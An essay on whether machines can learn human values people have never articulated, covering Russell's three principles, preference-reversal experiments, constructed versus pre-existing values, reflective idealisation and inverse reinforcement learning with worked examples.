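# Can machines learn human values that people have never articulated for themselves?

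## The question, where it comes from and the terms it needs

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines can find out what people care about. People have never put much of what they care about into words. In a well-worn illustration of the trouble this causes, the fridge is empty, the children are hungry, and a domestic robot puts the cat in the oven. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used this example in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). John C. Havens, who writes about technology and well-being, gave Beard another version in *Author and Hieroglyph Community Member John C. Havens*. In his version, the cat is in danger because a kitchen robot that can cook 10,000 recipes needs chicken for one of them and cannot find any.

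In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) describes a robot that cooks its owner's cat. He attributes the disaster to the robot missing one fact, that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. The owner never told the robot this because she never had a reason to say it to anyone.

The example is a little too easy. Nearly all cat owners would object to cooking their cat, and Russell expected machines to learn many such shared values from books, films and the web. A value that sets one person apart from others is harder to learn, because it doesn't appear in those sources and the person may never have said it aloud.

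### Havens's question

Havens was a professional actor for over 15 years and then a public relations executive, according to the Machine Ethics Podcast's *Metrics for wellbeing with John C. Havens*, and he later directed the AI ethics initiative of IEEE, the engineers' professional association. In June 2015 The Guardian published an article in which he wrote that companies should build ethical frameworks into their products by tracking how people live their values. Low (2015), in *The Ethics of AI*, reposted it on the 23rd with the robot and the cat in the headline. Russell had already been making his own case in public. His interview came out in April, and CRASSH's *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2015) announced a Cambridge lecture on 15 May in which he would call for "a fundamental reorientation of the field".

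Havens told Beard that the central question of his book *Heartificial Intelligence*, then due out in February 2016, was "How will machines know what we value if we don't know ourselves?" Havens (2017) put the question to engineers in *The Fleeting Opportunity to Create our Values by Design*, an opinion piece for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, and insisted that it was not rhetorical. In a talk on AI ethics, Havens (2018) said that he liked puns but meant this question seriously.

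The cat's owner does not quite fit the question, because she knows she doesn't want the cat cooked and has just never said so. Havens's wording suggests he means people who could not say what they value even if asked. His remedy, covered in a later section, is that people should identify and codify their values (write them down in a form that another person or a machine can apply) before algorithms assign values to them.

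### Russell's three principles

Russell starts from the same fact about people and goes the other way. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and again in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles for building machines. In paraphrase:

1. The machine has a single aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can.
2. At the start, it is unsure what those preferences are.
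3. Whatever it finds out about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

Under this plan, nobody has to write anything down first. Russell says in the essay that people "cannot necessarily articulate" their values and needs, so engineers should build machines that respond to those needs anyway. By the time Quanta Magazine returned to the subject after the book came out, several laboratories were teaching robots the preferences of people "who never articulated them and perhaps aren't even sure what they want".

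"Behaviour" here includes answering a question. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* reports a talk in which Russell's preferred robot sees the empty fridge and the cat, then phones the mother to ask. The robot calls because of the second principle, and the off-switch game, a small model that Russell and his collaborators built, formalizes the reason.

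In Quanta Magazine's version, a robot named Robbie decides whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room's value to Harriet is between −40 and +60, with an average of +10, while doing nothing has a value of 0. Booking without asking therefore has an average value of 10. If Robbie asks first, Harriet says yes when the room's value to her is above 0 and no when it is below, so each negative value is replaced by 0. If every value in the range is equally likely, asking has an average value of (1/100) × ∫₀⁶⁰ u du = 18.

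But Harriet has to know whether she would like the room. If she has no idea and tosses a coin, asking earns half of 10, which is 5, so Robbie would do better to book without asking.

Havens's question does apply to Russell's scheme. The three principles don't require people to *state* their preferences, but the basic model behind them assumes that people *know* their goal. In this model, the assistance game, a human and a robot work together towards the human's goal. Russell says this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and mentions an extension to people who don't know their own preferences. The simpler assumption is still common. Both *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describe a game in which the human knows the objective and the robot does not.

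### Values, preferences and endorsement

Russell's principles are about preferences and Havens's question is about values. The two words have different meanings, though writers on AI often use them interchangeably.

A preference ranks one particular option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison. A value is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge the options. Preferring chicken to tofu one evening may be only a matter of taste. But if someone won't cook her cat, won't leave it in a hot car, and pays a vet's bill she can't really afford, those three preferences probably reflect one value.

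This way of defining a value comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 described values as "trans-situational goals" that differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) restates the definition and his original list of ten values, which includes power, pleasure and personal success as well as benevolence and tradition. A value in this sense is a fact about a person, whether or not anyone else approves. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), instead treats values as facts about what is good or bad and about what people ought to promote. Russell is closer to Schwartz. He told his 2017 audience that by values he means whatever a person would prefer their life to be like.

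Schwartz also built the questionnaire that researchers now use to check some machines' guesses about people's values. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of what a chatbot can gather from a month of casual talk, uses it as a baseline. The current version, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), has 57 items, three for each of the 19 narrower values that Schwartz and his colleagues later distinguished. Each item describes another person in one sentence, such as "It is important to her to care for nature" (reproduced in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*). The respondent marks how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

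Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, used a questionnaire that never mentions the word "value". They explain that this indirect method allows for people who may not have articulated their values. Schwartz's earlier survey asked respondents to rate 57 abstract values directly, and it worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the newer questionnaire on 53,472 people. It reliably measured 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of the 49 groups, and two more in most of them.

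Psychologists were using paper questionnaires to infer unarticulated values well before anyone used chatbots to do it. GESIS, a German social science institute, says that in a 21-item version, the researcher infers what respondents value from the people they see as like themselves. The results are coarse. For example, a high score for looking after one's own circle does not show whether the respondent counts a pet cat as part of that circle.

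Preferences are usually learned in one of two ways. An observer can infer them from what someone chooses (revealed preferences), or the person can report them in answer to a question (stated preferences). The categories can overlap. Under the *revealed preference* entry in the HTA Glossary, a reference for health technology assessment, responses to an investigator's questions can reveal preferences too. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no mention of mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him. Still, Hawkins (2025), in *Stating the revealed preferences of choice*, complains that researchers commonly treat revealed preferences as the gold standard and stated ones as a last resort. That habit is poorly suited to studying unarticulated values, because a choice reveals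 something only about the options a person has actually faced.

A system infers a value when it attributes one to a person on the evidence of behaviour, speech or answers. It assigns a value when it acts on an inferred or default value that the person has neither seen nor endorsed, where endorsing a value means accepting, on reflection, that it is one's own. A robot might wrongly infer that a family would be willing to eat their cat. If it phones the mother to check, she corrects it, and it has not assigned a value. If it lights the oven to cook the cat, it has assigned the family a value. A robot that correctly infers that the family would not eat the cat, and leaves it alone without asking, has also assigned them a value. Havens warned Beard that algorithms would end up assigning people values of their own, and the warning seems to apply to correct inferences as well as wrong ones.

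### Four kinds of unarticulated value

An unarticulated value is one that the person who holds it has not put into words. People have different reasons for this, and those reasons affect what a machine could learn.

Sometimes people haven't articulated a value simply because nobody has asked them about it. A woman may think that a host should never let a guest walk home alone late at night, and act on it for fifty years without ever having occasion to say it, though she could say it at once if asked. The cat's owner is in the same position, and a single phone call is enough to get the answer.

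Other values are tacit, meaning they guide what a person does but the person can't describe them well. A grandfather settles his grandchildren's quarrels in a way they all find fair. When his daughter asks how he does it, he says something about taking turns, which isn't what he does. Schwartz and Cieciuch leave room for this when they write that values motivate behaviour "consciously or unconsciously". Preferences can be tacit too. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that anyone on the street, asked what they want from a self-driving car, would say collision avoidance. But very safe cars go too slowly and brake so often that their passengers feel sick. The passengers also wanted other things, which they didn't mention. When people are asked about their tacit values, they give thin or wrong answers, and watching what they do may work better.

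Values can also be untested, because the situation that would require a choice has never come up. A man cares about loyalty to his friends and about honesty at work, and no friend of his has ever stolen from his employer. He can name both values but can't say which he would put first, and if he guesses, he may be wrong. Watching him doesn't help much either. Gabriel notes that behaviour is informative about the choices people meet in real life, so rare situations such as emergencies are hard to model, though they can matter a great deal morally.

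Finally, the value may not have formed yet. A couple expecting their first child may have no view on how much privacy a teenager should have. If a friend asked, they would come up with an answer, but it might be different if another friend asked.

Philosophers who study preference describe part of this question in terms of completeness. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options A and B, the person ranks A at least as high as B or B at least as high as A (A ≽ B or B ≽ A). Real people's preferences have gaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts by how a person could close them. Some gaps can be closed in only one way, because the person already had a full ranking and only needed to reflect to find it. Others could be closed in several ways, so the outcome is "genuinely undetermined". A few may never be closed; the entry's example is a person who cannot say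 whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

A value nobody has asked about has one correct description, while an unformed value has several or none. The man with the loyal streak is harder to place. There may already be a fact about what he would put first, or he may settle it only when he has to choose. The answer to "Can machines learn it?" may well differ for each of the four kinds, and for his kind it depends on whether that fact already exists, which people disagree about.

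### Three things "learn" can mean

In the Quanta Magazine interview, Russell uses a morning routine to explain how a robot might learn from watching. The robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind up some brown round things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. Russell says the robot should learn that coffee is part of what the owner values in the morning.

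The least a machine could learn is to *predict a person's choices*. It can correctly predict every day for a year that she will drink coffee at seven without having learned why she drinks it.

*Identifying the value behind the choices* is a further step. She may like the taste, need to be alert by eight, or treasure fifteen minutes with her husband before the children wake. On an ordinary morning, all of these predict the same cup of coffee. They predict different choices when her husband is away or someone offers her a caffeine pill. Havens told Beard that he thought most manufacturers stop once they have found a pattern in someone's behaviour, while Russell goes on to ask what human value the pattern reflects.

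The most demanding sense is *arriving at something she would endorse*. If she is trying to give up coffee, a robot that has her cup ready at seven has predicted her correctly, and may even have identified what drives her, but she would rather it hadn't made the coffee. Russell raised a similar case about people who sneak food from the fridge at night. He wants the robot to understand their motive and, if appropriate, help them resist it. Gabriel gives reasons to think such cases are common. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and people who have had few opportunities sometimes learn to want very little. A machine could model such a person accurately and still produce a description that the person would reject on reflection.

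Prediction can also be possible before the other two are. A machine might correctly predict how the expectant couple will treat their teenager in fifteen years, even though neither of them yet holds any value on the matter for it to identify.

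## Whether a value exists before it is put into words

A machine can discover an unarticulated value only if that value already exists. The couple expecting their first child may not have one, and psychologists disagree about how often this is true of other people. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) illustrates the possibilities with a story from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about how three baseball umpires judge pitches. One says he calls them as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

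Each umpire stands for a view about values. On the realist view, a person's values exist as her body temperature does, and she reads and reports them as well as she can, perhaps with some bias. On the direct-knowledge view, she knows them as she knows the multiplication table, so she cannot misread them. On the constructive view, she often makes up the value or preference while answering a question about it. Slovic thinks the evidence fits the constructive view best.

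If the realists are right, a machine needs a better way to measure values. If people know their values directly, it only needs to ask. But if people construct their answers, whoever asks the question helps shape the answer, and "learning" is a slightly misleading word for what the machine does.

### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on preferences, which test whether two equivalent ways of asking about a preference produce the same ranking. They should if the preference exists before anyone asks, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale agree about which of two objects is heavier because the objects already have weight. Decision researchers call this consistency *procedure invariance*.

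Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tried it on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino. Forty-four people completed the game, playing with their own money against a professional dealer. Seven of them worked as dealers in Las Vegas themselves, and the others included a mathematician and a sheep rancher. One pair of bets went like this:

- The P bet (P for probability) has an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
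- The $ bet has a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The two have the same expected value, meaning the average result over many plays:

- P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips
- $ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) ≈ 13.2 − 4.2 = 9 chips

In the first half of the game, players saw the bets in pairs and chose which to play. In the second half, they saw one bet at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The dealer then spun a roulette wheel to generate an offer. If the offer matched or beat the player's price, she sold the bet for the amount of the offer, not the price she had named. She therefore did best to name her true minimum, because a higher price could make her miss offers she would have liked to take, and a lower one could make her sell the bet for less than it was worth to her.

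Slovic reports that players chose the two bets in this pair about equally often, but put the higher price on the $ bet about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher.

Each answer is reasonable by itself. Somebody who likes to win often can choose the P bet, and somebody who dreams of 79 chips can ask a lot for the $ bet. The problem is that the same person gave both answers. Suppose she prices the $ bet at 14 chips and the P bet at 8. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, a dealer could sell her the $ bet for 14, let her swap it for the P bet she prefers, and buy the P bet back for 8. She would then be 6 chips poorer and have no bet, and the dealer could repeat the trades. Some people in an earlier laboratory study still stuck to both answers, which left them open to this kind of loss.

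Careless mistakes can't explain the pattern, because they would run in both directions. Over all ten pairs of favourable bets, players chose the P bet 229 times and then priced the $ bet higher 185 of those times (81%). After choosing the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 10% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not by enough. They also offered bets that lose money on average, where they expected players to start from the amount they could lose. The reversals on these bets ran the other way, as they predicted.

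Most games used five-cent chips, so participants may not have been trying very hard. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible ways to explain the result away, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. In 1979 they ran their own experiments, with the stated aim of discrediting the psychologists' work as applied to economics, and still found the reversals.

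Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced the effect mainly to people overpricing long shots. A price is an amount of money, so the money in a bet gets more weight when people price bets than when they choose between them. Slovic describes a test of this explanation in which researchers replaced the cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

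Reversals did disappear in two later studies of markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and faced heavy fines for inconsistency. This could support the realist, since the players may have been finding out what they liked. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, takes up Plott's suggestion that people have tastes but may not know them until they have tried things. But heavy fines would also teach consistency to someone who had no preference to begin with. And few decisions that involve people's deeper values come up repeatedly with feedback.

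### Lives, clean air and a death sentence

Gambles are an odd place to look for values. Slovic also reports studies of things people care about more.

In one study, respondents compared two highway safety programmes. Programme X would save more lives, at a higher cost per life, and 67% chose it. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. If the missing figure was X's cost of $55 million and a respondent wrote in a lower one, the researchers inferred that she thought $55 million was too much and would choose the cheaper programme. By this method, only 4% favoured X. It is unclear which result reflects the public's view of what a life is worth. In another study, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also put a cash value on each. Of these people, 41% chose the cleaner air but put the higher price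 on the computer.

Language models can also rank gambles differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. The LessWrong post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken. In the main version of the test, choices and prices implied conflicting rankings 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The models may have learned this pattern from written accounts of the human experiments. Even so, a system that uses a language model to estimate what somebody would want could get one answer by asking the model to choose between options and another by asking it to price them.

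These effects have limits. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, recall an Eddie Izzard sketch in which an inquisition offers people death as one of their options, and remark that no trick known to social psychology would get anyone to prefer it. They find real decisions, such as choosing a vocation, much less clear-cut. The highway study has the same limit. The amount of money people would trade for a life changed with the question, but nobody turned out to be indifferent to road deaths.

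### Labile values

In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter first published in 1980, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein call values "labile" when they shift easily with how someone asks about them. They focus on people who don't know what they want or find it hard to judge. A questioner can confuse such people, so that their answers vary at random, or can hint at the "correct" response and push them all the same way. A less obvious error matters most for machines. A neat question suggests that the respondent has a clear and coherent opinion, so she produces one, more extreme than any she held before. If the expectant couple had answered a question about teenage privacy on a scale from 1 to 10, no one could have told from the number that they made it up on the spot.

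In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) say that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to construct specific preferences "from more basic values". On this view, the basic values already exist and people infer their preferences from them, looking for cues in a world that may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. This is more moderate than the position of the psychologist David Krantz, who came close to denying that underlying values exist when he suggested, in a passage that Slovic quotes, that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized".

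This reading seems to fit the experiments best, judging by the highway figures.

The respondents cared about lives and about public money before anyone questioned them, but they had not decided how much public money saving a life was worth. They had to work that out when asked, and the form of the question affected how they did it.

*Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey of about 800 family-practice patients, who gave a median importance of 10 out of 10 both to living as long as possible and to being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Treatment can force a choice between those two, and the ratings don't show which a patient would choose. Dickert and Slovic (2011), in *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions*, accept that preferences partly express values a person already has, even though wording and passing moods affect those preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999),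 in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say most researchers hold a similar middle view, in which people construct preferences when they are new to something.

The middle position changes what a good questioner should do. Economists often survey people about what they would pay to protect a wetland. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic object that people may care a great deal about wetlands without holding that value in dollars. They want survey designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects", helping respondents build an answer they can defend. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, writing about doctors, saw a danger in this. If a doctor's explanation helps construct the patient's preference, the doctor can't claim just to have supplied facts and left the decision to the patient. Slovic reports that MacLean advised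 doctors to do the constructing consciously and without dominating the patient. A machine that interviews people about their values faces the same problem, with many more people than a doctor sees.

### Taylor and the unease that gets a name

The philosopher Charles Taylor reached a related conclusion without experiments. He starts by distinguishing two ways of judging one's own desires, which *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) explains with ice cream. Someone who picks vanilla over strawberry because she feels like it is making a *weak evaluation*, and it doesn't matter if she prefers strawberry tomorrow. Someone who drops the ice cream to save a drowning child is making a *strong evaluation*, because she judges one desire worthier than the other. If she stopped caring about drowning children, she would be frightened and couldn't dismiss it as a change of taste.

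Taylor calls humans "self-interpreting animals" because he thinks they understand themselves through judgments of this kind, and that this understanding is part of what they are. When someone finds words for what matters to her, she is trying to be faithful to something she already sensed, but the words also give it a shape it didn't have. Unlike a temperature, which stays the same when a patient is told it, a feeling can change when someone is told what it is.

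Suppose a woman feels uneasy after every phone call with her sister, who looks after their elderly mother. After months without a name for the feeling, she decides it is guilt. Feeling guilty partly means seeing oneself as having done wrong, so she now sees her missed visits as a failure to do her share, and she starts driving over on Sundays. If she had called the feeling resentment, she would have seen herself as the wronged one, remembered that her sister arranged everything without consulting her, and phoned less. Within a year, the two names would have led to different relationships with her sister, and probably to different views about what family members owe one another.

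A realist would say that one could have checked whether she felt guilt or resentment before she named it. If the unease got worse when her sister thanked her, that suggests guilt, and if it got worse when her sister gave her instructions, that suggests resentment. Sometimes this check would show that one of the names is wrong, which Taylor allows for, since he thinks people can misdescribe themselves. But she might well have felt some of both, and in that case naming the feeling partly shapes it as well as reporting it. It also matters who suggests the name. If she describes the phone calls to a chatbot and it replies that she sounds guilty, she may accept that word because it came first.

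Taylor holds that strong evaluations are subject to standards independent of what a person happens to want, so calling something worthy doesn't make it worthy. The words available to a person also matter. Taylor (1994), in *Precis of Sources of the Self*, ties people's understanding of their own agency to their understanding of their moral and spiritual situation, and says that it varies over history. A woman in another century might have called the same unease a sin, or had no special word for it.

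### What realists say in reply

Realists can accept nearly all the experimental results and still resist the conclusion. Lichtenstein and Slovic did so in 1972, when they wrote that the strain of combining different kinds of information drives people to shortcuts that "do an injustice to" their "underlying system of values". On their original reading, the casino players had values and the pricing task distorted them. Slovic later moved towards the constructive view, although the casino data had not changed.

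Mellers, Weber and colleagues made this reading precise in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*. Their subjects ranked apartments differently when choosing between them than when rating how attractive each one was. The researchers could explain the conflict by assuming that each feature's worth to a person stayed the same while its weight or the person's strategy changed. The more important attribute affected choices more than ratings. For example, someone who cares more about low rent than a short commute might choose the cheap flat but rate the well-placed one higher. A machine could recover the same underlying values from either answer, but only if it had the right model of both tasks. Even a good fit shows only that stable values are compatible with the answers.

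Another argument on the realist side is that values tend to be stable over time. When people retake the same values questionnaire some years later, the order of their broad priorities has usually changed only a little. Someone who put security well above excitement at forty will probably still do so at forty-five. Medical writers often include this stability in their definitions of values. For instance, *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research* assumes without testing that personal values are at least minimally stable and that preferences are more fluid.

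The stability is real evidence, but it's weaker than it looks because a repeated questionnaire uses the same procedure both times. The casino experiment revealed inconsistencies by changing the procedure. A player who always overprices long shots would seem perfectly stable if asked only for prices.

The best realist argument, to my mind the one the others depend on, is about what a value is.

A value can be a disposition to judge in a certain way rather than a sentence in someone's head. A disposition can exist before anything triggers it, just as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it. The cat's owner was disposed to refuse long before the robot opened the oven. *When Values Conflict* describes the same thing in public planning, where a person may not be conscious of a goal until analysis shows that his favourite plan threatens it.

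Having a disposition isn't enough to have a value, though. The casino player was disposed to choose the P bet and also to put a higher price on the $ bet. Both dispositions existed before the game began, but together they don't amount to a preference for either bet. The cat's owner is different because all her dispositions agree. She'll refuse the dish whether we offer her a choice, ask her for a price, or describe it tenderly. So a value seems to exist beforehand to the extent that different fair ways of asking would lead to the same answer. A machine can check that, at least roughly, by asking in more than one way.

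### What a person would want on reflection

Some writers on AI define a person's values as what she would want if she knew more and had thought about it longer. Philosophers call these idealised values. In this sense, a man who orders fish because he doesn't know it has gone off doesn't want to eat it. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed building an advanced AI around a version of this idea that covered all of humanity, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wanted to be and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

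Extrapolation is appealing when people can't say what they value, because it doesn't require them to have the answer now. Soares describes this problem in *The Value Learning Problem*, another paper from the institute, where he asks how a system could act as its operators intend when they have "poor introspective access to their own goals and evaluation criteria". Extrapolation is also compatible with the constructive view. If people build their preferences while answering, there could still be a fact about what they would build under the best conditions.

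But there may be more than one fact about what a person would want on reflection. Suppose the man who values both loyalty and honesty, and has never had to choose between them, spends a month reading about whistle-blowers and then talks to people whose friends informed on them. Now suppose he has the conversations first. Early conclusions affect which books he picks up next and which objections he takes seriously, so he could end up putting honesty first in one version and loyalty first in the other. In both he is well informed, has thought hard and is content with his answer. "What he would want on reflection" then has no single meaning until someone specifies the path his reflection takes.

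A machine could count as a person's values only the conclusions they would reach by every reasonable path of reflection. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the person without an answer on the point they were unsure of. The person could instead choose the path, but they would be choosing it with their current values, which they haven't yet reflected on.

Readers of *The Value Learning Problem* raised two further difficulties when the institute announced it online. One pointed out that models of complex systems can be very sensitive to their starting conditions, so a small error in the machine's model of a person might grow into a large error about her considered wishes. This would be a problem even if every path of reflection led her to the same wishes. Another reader worried about what would happen if the extrapolation worked. If the machine concluded that making children sit at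 school desks is horrifying, and we would agree if we were wiser, we still couldn't tell now whether it was right or malfunctioning. The actual person has to endorse the conclusion, and she may reject what her wiser self would have accepted.

One small piece of evidence suggests that reflection can change people's minds less than one would think. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a randomized trial in which some seriously ill hospital patients deliberated about life-sustaining treatment while others had to answer on instinct. Across four scenarios, the two groups' preferences did not differ. Perhaps these patients already knew what they wanted. Or a short deliberation in hospital may be nothing like the reflection Yudkowsky had in mind, which would take years and much more information.

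### What this means for the four kinds

The woman who won't let a guest walk home alone is the easy case. Any sensible question would bring out her value, so realists and believers in direct knowledge can both have the machine ask her. The constructive view adds little here. On Taylor's view, saying the value aloud might have an effect, because once she has called it a host's duty, she may begin to judge other hosts by it. Further reflection probably wouldn't change her value.

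The grandfather who settles quarrels does not know his value directly, because he says he goes by "taking turns" but does something else. For a realist, the value is in the pattern of his decisions, and a machine that watches enough quarrels could find it. He seems to have constructed his own explanation for his daughter's benefit. Suppose the machine tells him that he sides with whichever child has had the worse day. If he recognises himself in that description, he may start doing it on purpose, as Taylor would expect, or he may decide on reflection that it's unfair to the more cheerful child and stop.

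The views differ most over the man torn between his friend and his employer. A realist can hold that he already ranks one loyalty above the other and will discover the ranking when he has to choose. On Fischhoff's account, he has both values but will construct the ranking only at that point, and the result may depend on whether he is asked about "turning in a friend" or "covering up a theft". Taylor would add that the description he settles on becomes part of how he understands himself afterwards. Appealing to what he would value after ideal reflection doesn't help if his reflection could go either way. A machine can learn that he holds both values and that they might conflict, but it shouldn't report which comes first unless it gets the same answer from several different questions.

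The expectant couple have no view on a teenager's privacy for anyone to report. They do have more basic values, probably including trust and their child's safety, and a machine could learn those. If it tells them what they think about privacy, it is helping to form that view, and they may later remember it as their own. After fifteen years as parents they would have a considered opinion, but what it was would depend a good deal on what their teenager was like.

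## Inferring values from what people do

A machine could try to infer how a grandfather settles his grandchildren's quarrels just by watching him, even though he can't explain it himself. Over a few dozen quarrels, it might record who started each one, who had the toy first, and which child had had the worse day, along with whose side he took. It could then look for the weights on the first three facts that best account for his decisions.

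Engineers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function for chess is easy to write (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody knows quite what to write for cleaning a table. The inverse method starts from someone's behaviour and works back to a reward function that would account for it. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng introduced it in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, shows that economists had already been using nearly the same mathematics to infer preferences from sequences of choices.

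### From actions back to wants

The method has three steps:

1. Record the situations a person was in and what she did in each.
2. Assume a rule that leads from wants to actions.
3. Search for the reward function that, under this rule, makes the recorded actions most likely.

The second step matters most. The simplest rule is that people always do what is best for them, but then a driver who misses her exit must have wanted to miss it. Most researchers therefore assume *noisy rationality*, which means that people usually pick the better option and do so more reliably when it is much better. The formula is:

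P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Here P(a | s) is the chance that the person takes action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is the value of that action to her, including what it leads to later, so grinding coffee beans can have a high value even if she hates the noise. The sum runs over all the actions open to her. β measures how reliably she chooses actions she values more. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high β she nearly always picks the action with the highest value.

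Brian Ziebart and his colleagues built a well-known version of the third step and applied it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The program describes each road by features such as length and steepness, and starts with an estimate of how much a driver cares about each. It works out which routes such a driver would take and compares them with the real ones. If the real driver climbs fewer hills than the simulated one, the program raises its estimate of how much he dislikes hills. It repeats this until the feature totals for the simulated and real routes match. Rawat and Rust report that the taxi model correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes that the researchers had held back from it. The largest published use they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips by travellers, few of whom could have said how many minutes they would give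 up to avoid a hill. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

The formula doesn't explain why people sometimes take the option with the lower value. Economists usually suppose that the person chose what was best for her, but that the observer couldn't see everything she cared about. Perhaps the driver went the long way round to pass her old school. Some machine learning researchers treat the same detour as a mistake. For a single choice, both interpretations give the same probabilities. But a navigation system designed to help her would keep the detour if she had a reason for it and remove it if it was a mistake.

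### Five mornings of coffee

Suppose a robot watches its owner choose between coffee and tea. It assumes that one is worth 1 more to her than the other, but doesn't know which, and it sets β to 1. If she values coffee more, the chance that she picks it on a given morning is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or about 73%. If she values tea more, the chance is about 27%. The first number is e (about 2.72) times the second, so each coffee multiplies the odds that she values coffee more by e. Five coffees in a row multiply the odds by e⁵, or about 148, so a robot that began with even odds is now more than 99% sure that she values coffee more.

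A third possibility is that she values tea more but reliably chooses against what she values, which corresponds to β = −1 in the formula.

| What the robot supposes | Value of coffee minus value of tea | β | Chance of coffee each morning | Chance of five coffees in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values coffee and follows her wants | +1 | 1 | 73% | 20.9% |
| She values tea and follows her wants | −1 | 1 | 27% | 0.14% |
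| She values tea and acts against her wants | −1 | −1 | 73% | 20.9% |

The first and third rows make the same predictions about each morning's drink, so no number of coffees changes the odds between them. If the robot started with the third row a thousand times less likely than each of the others, its odds against the first row would stay the same. By the seventh morning, though, the robot would rate the third row's contrary tea lover as more likely than the ordinary tea lover.

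β and the value gap enter the formula only as a product. The robot can double one and halve the other without changing any prediction, so it can't distinguish a woman who cares a lot and chooses carelessly from one who cares a little and chooses carefully. This is fairly harmless, since both prefer coffee. But multiplying both β and the value gap by −1 also leaves the product unchanged, and that reverses the preference the robot infers.

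The third row is less strange than it looks. A woman whose doctor has told her to switch from coffee to tea may sincerely want to, but still reach for the coffee machine every morning before she is fully awake.

### Gaps that more watching can close

Researchers have long known that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some of these gaps do close with better data.

Suppose the owner takes the lift to the third floor every morning because the café is there. A reward function that places value on the coffee fits her behaviour perfectly, and so does one that places it on pressing the button marked 3. Their predictions differ only when the café moves to the fifth floor. Rawat and Rust describe a general way to produce this kind of false success, which is to give each action a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The resulting model reproduces her behaviour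 exactly but can be wrong about what she would do in any other situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that even if a machine knows how the world responds to every action and how heavily the person discounts the future, her behaviour fixes her rewards only up to an adjustment that can move value between a goal and the steps that lead to it.

Watching her after the café has moved would settle the matter. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to recover the rewards, up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. An experiment with simulated robots shows why this is worth the effort. Researchers trained four-legged "ants" to walk by example and then disabled two of their legs. An ant that had learned a reward tied to its original body failed completely, while one whose reward carried over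 to the new body learned to crawl.

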